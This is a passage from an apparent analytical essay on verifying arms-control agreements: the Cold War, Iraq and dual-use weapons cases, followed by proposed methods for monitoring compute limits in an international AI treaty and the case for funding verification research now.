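Here *d* is the discount factor (how much a payoff in the next round is worth now), *a* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, *t* is the chance that A detects a failed attempt, and *k* is the cost of an attempt. *N* is what B could expect from a conflict after newly arming, *F* is what B gets if the deal collapses, and *S* is the total saving from having a deal.

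Suppose the disputed goods are worth 1 in each round and the discount factor is 0.9. All the rounds together are then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. An attempt to arm costs 0.15 and succeeds one time in five. In a conflict, B expects 6 if it has newly armed and 3.5 if it has not, while A expects 5.5 as long as B is closed.

1. Without a deal, B keeps trying to arm, at an expected total cost of 0.15 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.54. With these numbers A does better to put up with this than to fight, so a deal would save 0.54. Without one, B ends up with 3.5 and A with about 5.96.
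2. If B cheats once on a deal, its expected gain is 0.9 × 0.2 × (6 − 3.5) − 0.15, or 0.30.
3. The most A can offer B for complying is the 0.54 that the deal saves, which is worth about 0.48 after discounting. B loses this if the attempt succeeds or if A detects a failed one, so the deal needs 0.48 × (0.2 + 0.8*t*) to be at least 0.30.
4. The chance of detection, *t*, therefore has to be at least 0.53.

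If A's satellites and spies detect only 20 per cent of failed attempts, A needs inspectors to make up the difference. Suppose A's expected value from a conflict rises by 1 for each unit of extra openness, while B's stays at 3.5. At a detection chance of 0.6, A could expect 5.9 from a conflict, less than the 5.96 it would get if the deal lapsed. Above about 0.66, A does better from conflict than from a lapsed deal, so it needs a larger share to stay in the deal and less is left to reward B. At 0.80, A needs 6.1 and B's fallback is 3.5, leaving 0.4 to reward B. The expected penalty for cheating is then 0.9 × 0.84 × 0.4, or 0.302, which is so close to the 0.30 gained by cheating that the deal would fail with any more openness.

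B must also prefer the deal to shutting out the inspectors and arming openly. With these numbers, this condition sets a looser ceiling of about 0.87.

If A's expected payoff from conflict rose by 3 for each unit of extra openness, it would already be about 6.5 at the minimum detection chance of 0.53. That would leave almost nothing to reward B.

| Chance of detection without inspection | Rise in A's conflict value per unit of extra openness | Is a deal possible? |
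|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | Yes, if inspection raises detection to 0.53 or more |
| 0.2 | 1 | Yes, if inspection raises detection to between 0.53 and 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 3 | No |
| 0.6 | Any | Yes, without inspection |

With these numbers, inspection stops being a solution once the rise exceeds about 1.4. Technology could help by raising the chance of detection without inspection, as a better satellite does in the last row, or by reducing how much A gains from each unit of openness, as an information barrier does.

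How much inspectors would reveal depends partly on the weapon. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, which would require visits to a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons, which could take inspectors to many military bases. It also depends on what else is at the site, which they use to explain why the Iran nuclear deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

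Soviet behaviour gives the model some support. In 1959 the Soviet Union agreed to inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets, while refusing them at home. Coe and Vaynman describe how it told the United Nations that same year that inspections before disarmament was complete could harm national security, and proposed making them more intrusive as disarmament progressed. But Antarctica is weak evidence about arms races, because the Soviet Union did not have to give up any weapons there.

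### Inspectors in Iraq

Coe and Vaynman apply the model in most detail to Iraq between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz. Outside monitoring had worked badly there. Before the Gulf War, Iraq hid how far its nuclear programme had advanced, and for years afterwards it concealed parts of that programme and most of its work on biological weapons. Outsiders learned of this hidden work only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected following a family dispute.

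American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They based this almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had previously hidden its programmes so well that a lack of direct evidence did not reassure them.

Inspectors from UNSCOM, a United Nations body, could have learned more in Iraq, but Saddam Hussein was afraid to open the sites they most needed to see. These were the palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

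Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. They were talking in private, so their fear was probably real. Most senior American officials instead took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. A common explanation since the war is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have weapons, but Koblentz finds no evidence for this and a lot against it.

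Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that Iraq would otherwise have had no reason to refuse inspections. They also report that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and that plan would have given it a reason to refuse permanent inspections even if they revealed nothing else. A large enough reward might have persuaded Iraq to abandon the plan, but it is not clear that Washington would have offered one.

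They also argue that inspectors could have settled the question at modest cost, because the Iraq Survey Group did so despite an insurgency. But that group worked after the invasion, when Saddam's government could no longer refuse access.

The case also shows the limits of using a neutral inspector. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a country was complying. UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral, but its neutrality gave Iraq little protection if the CIA could use its visits.

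### Whether secrecy explains the politics

According to Coe and Vaynman, American hawks and doves mainly disagreed about how likely the Soviets were to cheat and how much it would matter, so doves would accept light monitoring that hawks would reject. If inspections had been harmless, the two governments could have agreed to whatever level satisfied the most suspicious hawk, so on this view domestic politics is an obstacle only because inspection is dangerous. Coe and Vaynman add that even people who believe in nuclear superiority should want to achieve it as cheaply as possible, so their belief alone should not prevent a deal.

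This is a good reply to opponents who worry about cheating, as John McCone apparently did in 1963, but not to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to keep testing underground whether or not the Soviets cheated. An agreement that preserves one side's superiority also requires the other to accept inferiority, which Leonid Brezhnev refused to do when Henry Kissinger proposed limits on MIRVs.

In the model, a deal is always worth having because it saves money on arms, and A can use the saving to reward B. The model includes no threats from other countries, which the United States cited when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It also treats each country as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out weapons laboratories and military services that want a new weapon for their own reasons.

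Another doubtful assumption is that A immediately learns when B has succeeded in arming. For well over a decade, Western governments could not prove that the Soviet biological weapons programme existed. If a country can hide a finished weapon as well as a failed attempt, cheating is more tempting than it is in the model.

The MIRV talks are a harder test than any of the cases Coe and Vaynman chose. Their theory implies that governments will agree on a limit without inspection if and only if outside monitoring is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat. In 1970 American scientific advisers thought the United States could safely monitor a ban without inspectors, but the United States and the Soviet Union still did not agree on one. A 10-kiloton limit on underground tests, which the United States could have monitored from outside by 1988, is a similar case.

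Coe and Vaynman could reply that the temptation to cheat was greater than those experts realised. But nobody can measure that temptation directly, and a small difference in it can decide whether the model allows a deal. In the example above, if B could expect 6.5 instead of 6 from a conflict after arming, no level of inspection would make a deal possible, even if A's conflict value rose by only 1 for each unit of openness. A scholar who infers the temptation from the failure of the talks can make the model fit any outcome, just as someone who infers political will from signatures can explain any treaty.

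Coe and Vaynman chose cases that differed in period, weapon and type of government. The arms races in those cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so they are important but not necessarily typical. Inspection risks were sometimes severe in each setting, but that does not show that they caused a large share of all failures. For the later Cold War, Coe and Vaynman rely on two comparisons, one between the 1964 freeze and SALT I and the other between the two rounds of INF talks. In both, the political situation changed along with the monitoring.

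Soviet refusals of inspections are also weaker evidence of a verification problem than they seem. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it expected the Soviets to refuse and wanted the moral high ground. The Soviets may have had good reasons to fear those inspections, but Washington may not have wanted a treaty in those cases.

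The model is therefore more convincing about what kind of monitoring governments will accept than about whether they want a limit.

### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two features of these dual-use technologies affect the chances of an agreement. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use. A battleship looks very different from a cargo ship, but many military drones look like commercial ones. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors who visit a drone factory may learn about many other products, while inspectors at an isolated nuclear plant learn little about the rest of the armed forces.

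They examined 24 technologies and divided them into 29 cases, because some technologies changed over time:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Two cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | Sixteen cases, including warships and artillery. Agreements rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Six cases, including nuclear technology. Agreements need intrusive inspections, which governments may accept | Five cases, including drones and cyber weapons. Agreements almost always fail |

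Nuclear technology shows why the second feature matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need to see inside. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets. But they mentioned no danger to anything outside the civil nuclear industry, and they recognised that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

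By the 1970s, satellites were hard to tell apart, and armed forces and businesses were using them more widely. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, all of which failed. The Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The United States said it would not use the shuttle as a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this.

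The evidence that verification was a real problem is stronger for the first round than for the later ones. In 1978, the Carter administration's senior officials thought a ban would be extremely difficult to verify, even though the administration wanted one. The Reagan administration's similar objection is weaker evidence, because many of its officials opposed any ban. In 1984 it also told Congress that inspections could expose sensitive information, but it was publicly defending its policy at the time.

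Vaynman and Volpe cover the whole range of weapons rather than a few chosen cases, which is an advantage over Coe and Vaynman's approach. But they are stricter with some cases than others. They expect agreements to fail when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they count the Biological Weapons Convention as support because its verification was poor. Governments did sign it, so it is at least a partial exception. They also explain SALT I differently from Coe and Vaynman, because they think Soviet missiles had become easier to tell from space rockets. One pair of negotiations cannot show which explanation is right.

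### What datasets add

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* extends her explanation of the INF Treaty to arms control in general. She argues that agreements become more likely when political change makes a government less certain how its rival will behave. The change might be a new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or public unrest.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a government if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the government loses 5 without monitoring but only 1 with monitoring, which costs 0.5 to operate.

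| Chance that the rival will cheat | Value without monitoring | Value with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 60% | −1.4 | 0.5 |
| 90% | −4.1 | −1.0 |

A government that trusts its rival does slightly better with an informal understanding. If it becomes less sure of its rival, it does better with a monitored agreement, a choice Vaynman calls hedging. She expects hedging governments to choose light monitoring, such as exchanging information. The bottom two rows follow the pattern of the INF Treaty. A government that had expected cheating becomes unsure enough to risk an agreement with intrusive monitoring.

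Vaynman's book uses the Adversarial Agreements Dataset, which includes pairs of countries that reached no agreement as well as pairs that did. The book grew out of her 2014 dissertation, which covered agreements from 1816 to 2007. She found there that leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other influences. Their effect on monitoring depended on how competitive the two countries had been beforehand. The book also has case studies of agreements between India and Pakistan in 1999, Egypt and Israel in 1979, and Iran and several powers in 2015.

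These results are evidence that political change matters, but they do not show that uncertainty is the reason. A new leader may make rivals less certain, but may also want different things. Historians can sometimes separate these explanations using internal records, as they have tried to do for Mikhail Gorbachev, but a table of leadership changes is not enough. The book also assumes that there are gains from cooperation, so it does not test whether governments lacked an arms limit worth agreeing on.

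Another approach is to score the verification in treaties that governments did sign. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements during a two-day research event at Uppsala University in April 2026. They used six measures:

- the number of verification mechanisms
- how much access inspectors have
- whether the inspectors are independent
- whether inspections happen automatically
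- provisions for national technical means
- how many stages of a weapon's life the monitoring covers

They gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and combined everything into a score out of 100.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
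| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged 13.97 points higher than those on low-risk weapons, but there were large exceptions. The biological weapons treaty scored low even though the weapons are dangerous, and Open Skies scored above the average for high-risk weapons. Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the politics of each negotiation. They think the American-Soviet treaties scored well because both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand strict verification.

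That is plausible, but the scores do not test it, because none of the six measures is political. The scores also depend on the chosen weights, which readers can change in an online tool, and the decimal places make them look more exact than they are. A treaty with a high score had many checks but may not have needed them. A limit on something satellites can easily count may score low because it needs few inspections.

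The scores cannot show what prevented agreements, because they cover only agreements that governments made. If every signed treaty on a dangerous weapon had strict verification, governments might have been unable to agree without it, or they might have added it easily once they had decided to cooperate. Distinguishing between these explanations requires information about negotiations that failed.

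Vaynman's dataset goes further by including cases with no agreement, and it covers other influences such as satellite surveillance and the balance of power. But most pairs of countries without an agreement were not close to one, and a country with satellites cannot necessarily verify a particular limit. To test whether verification was the binding constraint, researchers would need to record what each government could monitor when a negotiation failed, which inspections it would have accepted, and whether it wanted the limit. For many Soviet decisions, whether the government wanted the limit is still the hardest of these to establish, because historians have few records of what leaders said in private.

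## 2023 to 2026: what could be checked in an agreement on AI

No agreement limiting AI exists yet, but researchers are already trying to establish what governments could monitor. Daley sets out a useful test case in which the United States and China would each declare in advance every AI training run that used more than a set amount of computation, and let the other monitor it. Both could go on developing AI, but each would have some warning of what the other was building.

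Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, until it performs well on a large body of data. The computation is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Suppose the agreement covers training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training, performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. The smallest run that had to be declared would therefore take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 32,000 chips running for 90 days.

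Thresholds of this kind already exist in law. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But regulators rely on developers to report their own figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of the EU, the United States and Britain has set up an independent technical way to check them.

### What another country could see

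Governments could learn a good deal without permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite and infrared images, energy data, customs records, financial records and informants as sources. A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat.

The run in the example would need about 42 megawatts, assuming each chip and its share of the server draw 1.3 kilowatts. It would use only about a third of the power in a data centre with 100,000 such chips. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

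*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that searching for secret data centres might work if only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips mattered. For smaller sites, it favours tracking the chips instead. Satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre holds AI chips or ordinary ones. A determined government could also hide a data centre by building it underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or putting the computers inside a power station, where heavy electrical equipment would look normal.

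New chips are easier to follow because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Sales and customs records can show roughly how many a country has bought. But millions of AI chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where they are.

All these methods reveal capacity, but the agreement limits a particular use of it. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that unilateral monitoring is of limited use here, because governments cannot reliably see what each other's computers are doing. The SALT negotiators had a similar problem with missiles, so they counted launchers instead. Governments could likewise cap the size of data centres, but this would also restrict every other use of the chips.

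### What needs consent

With the other side's cooperation, monitors could count the chips, check the declared runs, and look for signs that the remaining chips were doing something else. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how much research each method still needed:

| Method | What it would establish | Research time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, with inspectors counting a sample | Where the chips are | Under 1 year |
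| Timed signals between chips and known servers | Roughly where the chips are, without a visit | 2–4 years |
| Records of each training run | What the operator says the chips did | Under 1 year |
| Re-running parts of a declared run | Whether the declared run took place | 1–5 years |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | That the groups cannot train a large model together | Under 1 year |
| Secure processors beside the chips | Whether the chips are doing what the operator says | 2–5 years |

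The registry is technically simple, but someone has to run it. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) rates the feasibility of detailed hardware inventories as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand them.

Timed signals can limit where a chip could be, because nothing travels faster than light. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within a few thousandths of a second, it cannot be in California. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, so the method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it away from the chip.

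Repeating parts of a training run is the most direct check on what a developer has declared about it. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights, along with the data and settings used between saves. A monitor picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the computation, and checks that it approximately reproduces the next set of weights. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 50 of them. Repeating 60 would expose at least one falsified interval about 96 per cent of the time and would take 6 per cent of the original computation. A developer might still be able to forge records that pass this check, and tests for such forgeries are incomplete.

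Even a perfect re-run shows only that the declared work took place. To rule out a second, secret run, monitors have to account for the rest of the chips' time. Over 90 days, a data centre with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days, and monitors would have to account for about 68 per cent of them to leave too few for a run above the threshold. In a country with 2 million chips, they would have to account for more than 98 per cent. This is difficult because the measurements are imprecise. For example, chips often repeat operations to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart describe how an operator could report 10²⁵ operations when its chips had done 1.5 × 10²⁵.

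Limiting the links between chips avoids much of this accounting. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust its weights, while a model answering questions in text needs to send out very little. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. The chips could still serve customers but would be of little use for a large training run, and inspectors would not need to read any code.

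### Six layers and how ready they are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the research organisation RAND, groups verification methods into six layers. It argues that each layer, if fully developed, could be enough to verify an agreement by itself.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a signed record of its work | A skilled attacker may defeat them, and replacing chips is expensive | Present in some chips, but probably not secure enough |
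| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned networking hardware | Needs development |
| Power and other sensors, with re-running | Readings show how hard the chips worked, to compare with the declaration | Imprecise, and open to forged records | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Largely ready |
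| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Staff may lie successfully | Largely ready |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepts and hacking | Hard for other countries to confirm | In use |

If three verification layers were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it about 88 per cent of the time. The real figure could be lower, because the technical layers all need trustworthy hardware and one flaw might affect several of them.

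Secure hardware has a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. A flaw in the chip itself is often impossible to repair, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore look closely at separate devices, which engineers could design purely for security and add to existing data centres.

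The three layers that rely on people are the closest to being usable. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254, so a large secret project would be at some risk of exposure. But the Soviet biological weapons programme kept its size secret for well over a decade despite employing tens of thousands of people. These layers will weaken as AI takes over more of the research and fewer people need to know about it.

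Two years after Scher and Thiergart made their estimates, the technical methods are still immature. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those most needed for a treaty were the least developed. Physical inspections and cloud companies' billing records are available now, but counting operations on the chip and proving that a training run took place still need basic development. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip methods would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. The confidential computing feature on the H100, which lets outsiders run an agreed test without seeing the model, does not work across several chips at once, and a large training run uses thousands.

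Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to be impossible to break into. Inspectors could rely on seals that show when someone has tampered with a device, as they do at nuclear sites.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes combining methods that could be added quickly to existing data centres. Network taps would record what the chips did, and re-running the computations would check those records. Each side would supply computers that it trusts, and the two sides would compare the results. They would therefore not need to build a single data centre that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart considered difficult.

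Harack and colleagues gave a similar overall estimate in July 2025. They thought that nobody could yet verify rules on the computations inside data centres, but that it would become possible in about five years if a serious effort were made. Their estimate is fairly robust to developments that would make verification harder, since they already assumed that training would spread easily over many sites and that algorithms would improve quickly.

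### Compared with earlier weapons

The weapons that governments managed to limit differed in how easy they were to see, how much they looked like civilian technology, and what else an inspector might learn. AI has something in common with several of them:

| | Visible from outside? | Similar to civilian use? | Secrets beside the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warships | Yes, during years of building | No | Few, since nobody had to go aboard |
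| Missiles in silos | Yes, though not the number of warheads | No | Few, while satellites did the counting |
| Mobile missiles | Poorly | No, though banned and permitted missiles looked alike | Designs of permitted missiles |
| Chemical plants | The plant, but not what it makes | Yes | Production methods and customers |
| AI training | The data centre, but not what it computes | Yes, often on the same chips | Model weights, algorithms, and military and intelligence work |

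AI training most resembles chemical production, but is in some ways harder to monitor. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that sarin has no civilian use, while the same group of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors may therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of testing for a substance. The agreement in the example avoids this judgment by counting operations whatever their purpose. In 1946, the Lilienthal board wanted to simplify inspection in much the same way, by making certain nuclear activities violations in themselves.

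Secrecy is a harder problem. At a chemical plant, inspectors can set their instrument to report only the chemicals the treaty covers. But checking a training run by repeating it requires processing the model's weights and code, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Shared data centres make this worse, because chips next to those running a commercial model may be doing intelligence work. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is optimistic that new tools could make rules credible without exposing such secrets. This has some practical support, since the UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot to run safety tests with the AI company Anthropic. But both sides were cooperating, and under a treaty the method would have to withstand a hostile government.

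AI also changes much faster than chemistry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. They also suggest that unusual patterns of chip use should trigger inspections automatically. Inspections would then not depend on a government requesting them, as challenge inspections under the chemical treaty do. No government has been willing to request one.

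### What counting operations would miss

A threshold measured in computing operations is useful only if large training runs remain the main source of dangerous capabilities. Scher and Thiergart expect better algorithms to make dangerous training runs possible with less and less computation.

If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability fell threefold each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations when the agreement began would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. About 3,600 chips could train it in 90 days, and nobody would have to declare it. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to monitor many more sites.

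Developers can also improve a model without a large new training run. Reasoning models, for example, do better when they spend more computation on each answer. Ansari lists other loopholes, such as training an existing model further or using a large model's output to train a smaller one. An agreement could count this computation too, but monitors would then have to track much of what the chips do every day.

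Spreading a training run over many sites makes it harder to find. A run split across sixteen sites of 2,000 chips each would draw less than 3 megawatts per site. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small, but further progress would undermine the limits on links between chips and might force inspectors to visit sites with only a few hundred chips. Using more sites would also require telling more people about the secret run.

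Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could permanently stop others from reaching a given level of AI capability. But they think monitoring could give governments time to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before the same capabilities become cheap.

### Whether better monitoring would help

Baker (2023) gave the most optimistic reading of the historical record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluding that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of monitoring AI training would be no worse than those that governments had managed in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their nuclear bases were, so governments might also disclose their data centres. Inspections might cost no more than those of civil nuclear plants. Governments could begin with a limited system and extend it,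 as they did when they accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

This conclusion depends on the preparation succeeding. Baker assumed that engineers would develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what the chips were computing, but in 2025 the study he led still listed severe, unsolved problems with chip security. He was also generous in judging which problems were manageable, because he compared each one with a nuclear agreement that had overcome something similar, while an AI agreement would face all of them at once.

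Daley is more cautious and gives three warnings:

- The evidence of compliance and the host's secrets are in the same place. Records of chip use could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computers and which sites do national security work.
- Better analysis catches more cheating, but it also extracts more secrets from the same data. A government has to consider what a rival might learn from stored records with future AI systems.
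- Governments decide politically how much uncertainty to accept. Opponents of an agreement can present every possible way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it.

Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying provides less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Its rival then demands more access, and the fear of spying grows. A more powerful monitor can therefore make agreement harder. Coe and Vaynman modelled the same trade-off. Here, AI makes both the monitoring and the spying more effective.

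The argument is plausible, but it applies mainly to monitors that work inside the other country's data centres. Better satellites helped make SALT I possible because they reduced the need for access. Governments can also break the cycle by asking for less, as the United States did before it signed the INF Treaty. Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the host can check exactly what leaves the site. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, though not against a hostile state.

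Monitoring also has to be quick. If it exposes a secret training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the warning comes too late. But a country in the lead may not want to give its rival early warning. If its leaders believe a short lead could become permanent, even a monitor that leaked nothing would not reassure them, because their rival would learn what they were building from the declaration itself.

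## The case for and against paying for AI verification research now

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues estimated that governments could verify rules on AI training in about five years if somebody made a serious effort. The United States and China have not agreed to any such rules. Paying for verification research now is a bet that the two countries will later want these rules and that the methods will be ready by then.

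### Why start early

Political openings can be short. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by Zaidi and Dafoe, who find that between 1944 and 1951 leaders seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive or extreme, such as the Baruch Plan. The chance to stop MIRVs before either side had finished testing them lasted only about two years.

Developing a way to monitor a limit often takes longer than that:

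| Method | Work began | Opening | Ready in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAGON satellites | 1964 | SALT I talks, 1969–72 | Yes, first flight in 1971 |
| Pooled seismic data | 1976 | Test ban talks, 1994–96 | Yes, as a prototype |
| X-ray scanner for a missile factory | 1983 | INF Treaty, 1987 | No, in use from 1990 |
| Trial inspections of chemical plants | Late 1980s | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes |
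| Confirming warheads without revealing their design | By 1996 | None yet | Still incomplete |

HEXAGON and the factory scanner each took six or seven years from first ideas to use. But the table overstates the value of early work. The two governments signed the INF Treaty without the scanner, and an improved version of an older satellite could have done much of HEXAGON's work. People also tend to forget research for treaties that never came about.

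The 1963 test ban talks are better evidence for starting early. Seismologists met the 1963 American standard within a few years, but by then Kennedy was dead and Khrushchev had lost power. Earlier research might have produced a complete ban, although the Senate could still have rejected it.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, apply this reasoning to AI. They do not assume that governments already want to pause large training runs, but they want to start building the means to enforce a pause because they think the chance to intervene could disappear within a few years.

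### Objections and replies

Better verification technology will not make a government want a limit. Nixon would have kept MIRVs however well the United States could have monitored a ban. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, and many officials expect AI to be very valuable. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that the superpowers agreed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading only once each was vulnerable to the other and both saw a benefit in restraint. They doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until they share some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

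This is a good reason not to expect research to produce an agreement by itself. But governments can change their minds faster than engineers can build equipment. The Soviet Union went from refusing inspections to proposing very intrusive ones within a few years. If such a change is likely enough, research is useful even without helping to cause it.

Research can also become a reason to wait. A government that dislikes a limit can pay for a study and then say it cannot negotiate until the study is finished. Frank Gaffney described officials using CORRTEX, the cable method for measuring nuclear tests, in roughly this way. People can also sincerely recommend waiting. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) calls for much more research on verification, but also says that the timing for AI arms control "may not be now". In the meantime,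 it suggests confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits.

Verification research is less likely to delay an agreement if it comes before the talks. Once talks begin, governments can sign an agreement with simpler checks and add better ones later, as they did with the scanner for the INF Treaty.

Better instruments may lead opponents of an agreement to demand more proof, as American officials did over the 150-kiloton test limit. More sensitive instruments also pick up more events that nobody can explain, such as the two near China's old test site in 2020.

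However, opponents can demand more proof whether or not the instruments improve. Governments that want an agreement can also accept weaker proof, as the United States did before it signed the INF Treaty. Research therefore gives opponents a new argument, but it is probably not the main reason they demand more.

The most serious objection is that monitoring tools can also serve espionage, as UN inspections in Iraq reportedly did. A device that can check how a company trained a model may also be able to copy the model. The best reply is that research can make tools less useful for spying, as Daley proposes. But that reply works only for research with that aim. A project that simply helped monitors learn more from each inspection could make governments less willing to allow inspections.

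### An illustrative calculation

A simple way to estimate the value of research is to multiply three numbers:

- the chance of a political opening
- how much a working method would raise the chance of agreement during that opening
- how much paying for research now would raise the chance that the method is ready in time

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of an opening in the next ten years. If it comes, the chance of agreement is 30 per cent with a working method and 10 per cent without one. Paying for research now raises the chance of having the method in time from 20 to 60 per cent. The research then raises the overall chance of an agreement by

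0.30 × (0.30 − 0.10) × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points. If the research cost $100 million, it would be worth paying for as long as an agreement was worth more than $100 million ÷ 0.024, or about $4.2 billion. All these numbers are invented, but they help to show which assumptions matter most.

If the chance of an opening is only 5 per cent, the research raises the chance of an agreement by 0.4 percentage points, and an agreement would have to be worth $25 billion to justify the cost.

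This assumes that research has no effect on whether governments want an agreement. But some governments may have no interest in a limit because they think nobody could check it. Suppose a working method would raise the chance of an opening from 5 to 15 per cent. The chance of agreement would then be 4.5 per cent with the method (0.15 × 0.30) and 0.5 per cent without it (0.05 × 0.10). Research makes the method 40 percentage points more likely to be ready, so it adds 0.40 × 4, or 1.6 points, to the chance of agreement. That is four times what it adds when the method has no effect on whether governments want an agreement.

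The calculation can also include the risk that governments use unfinished research as an excuse for delay. Suppose this lowers the chance of agreement without a working method from 10 to 5 per cent. With a 30 per cent chance of an opening, the research would then add 1.8 percentage points to the chance of agreement instead of 2.4.

| Assumption | Added chance of an agreement | What an agreement must be worth |
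|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of an opening | 2.4 points | $4.2 billion |
| The same, but research becomes a reason to wait | 1.8 points | $5.6 billion |
| 5% chance of an opening | 0.4 points | $25 billion |
| 5% chance, rising to 15% if a method is ready | 1.6 points | $6.3 billion |

The historical evidence is mixed on whether governments' willingness to sign arms control agreements depends on being able to verify them. American officials became willing to sign SALT I without inspections partly because they had come to trust their satellites. But the United States rejected a MIRV ban that its own advisers thought it could monitor.

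Money spent now probably makes the most difference if an opening for an agreement comes in about three to ten years. Most of the technical methods will not be ready by next year however much anyone spends, and within 20 years somebody may have developed them anyway.

### Whether an opening is near

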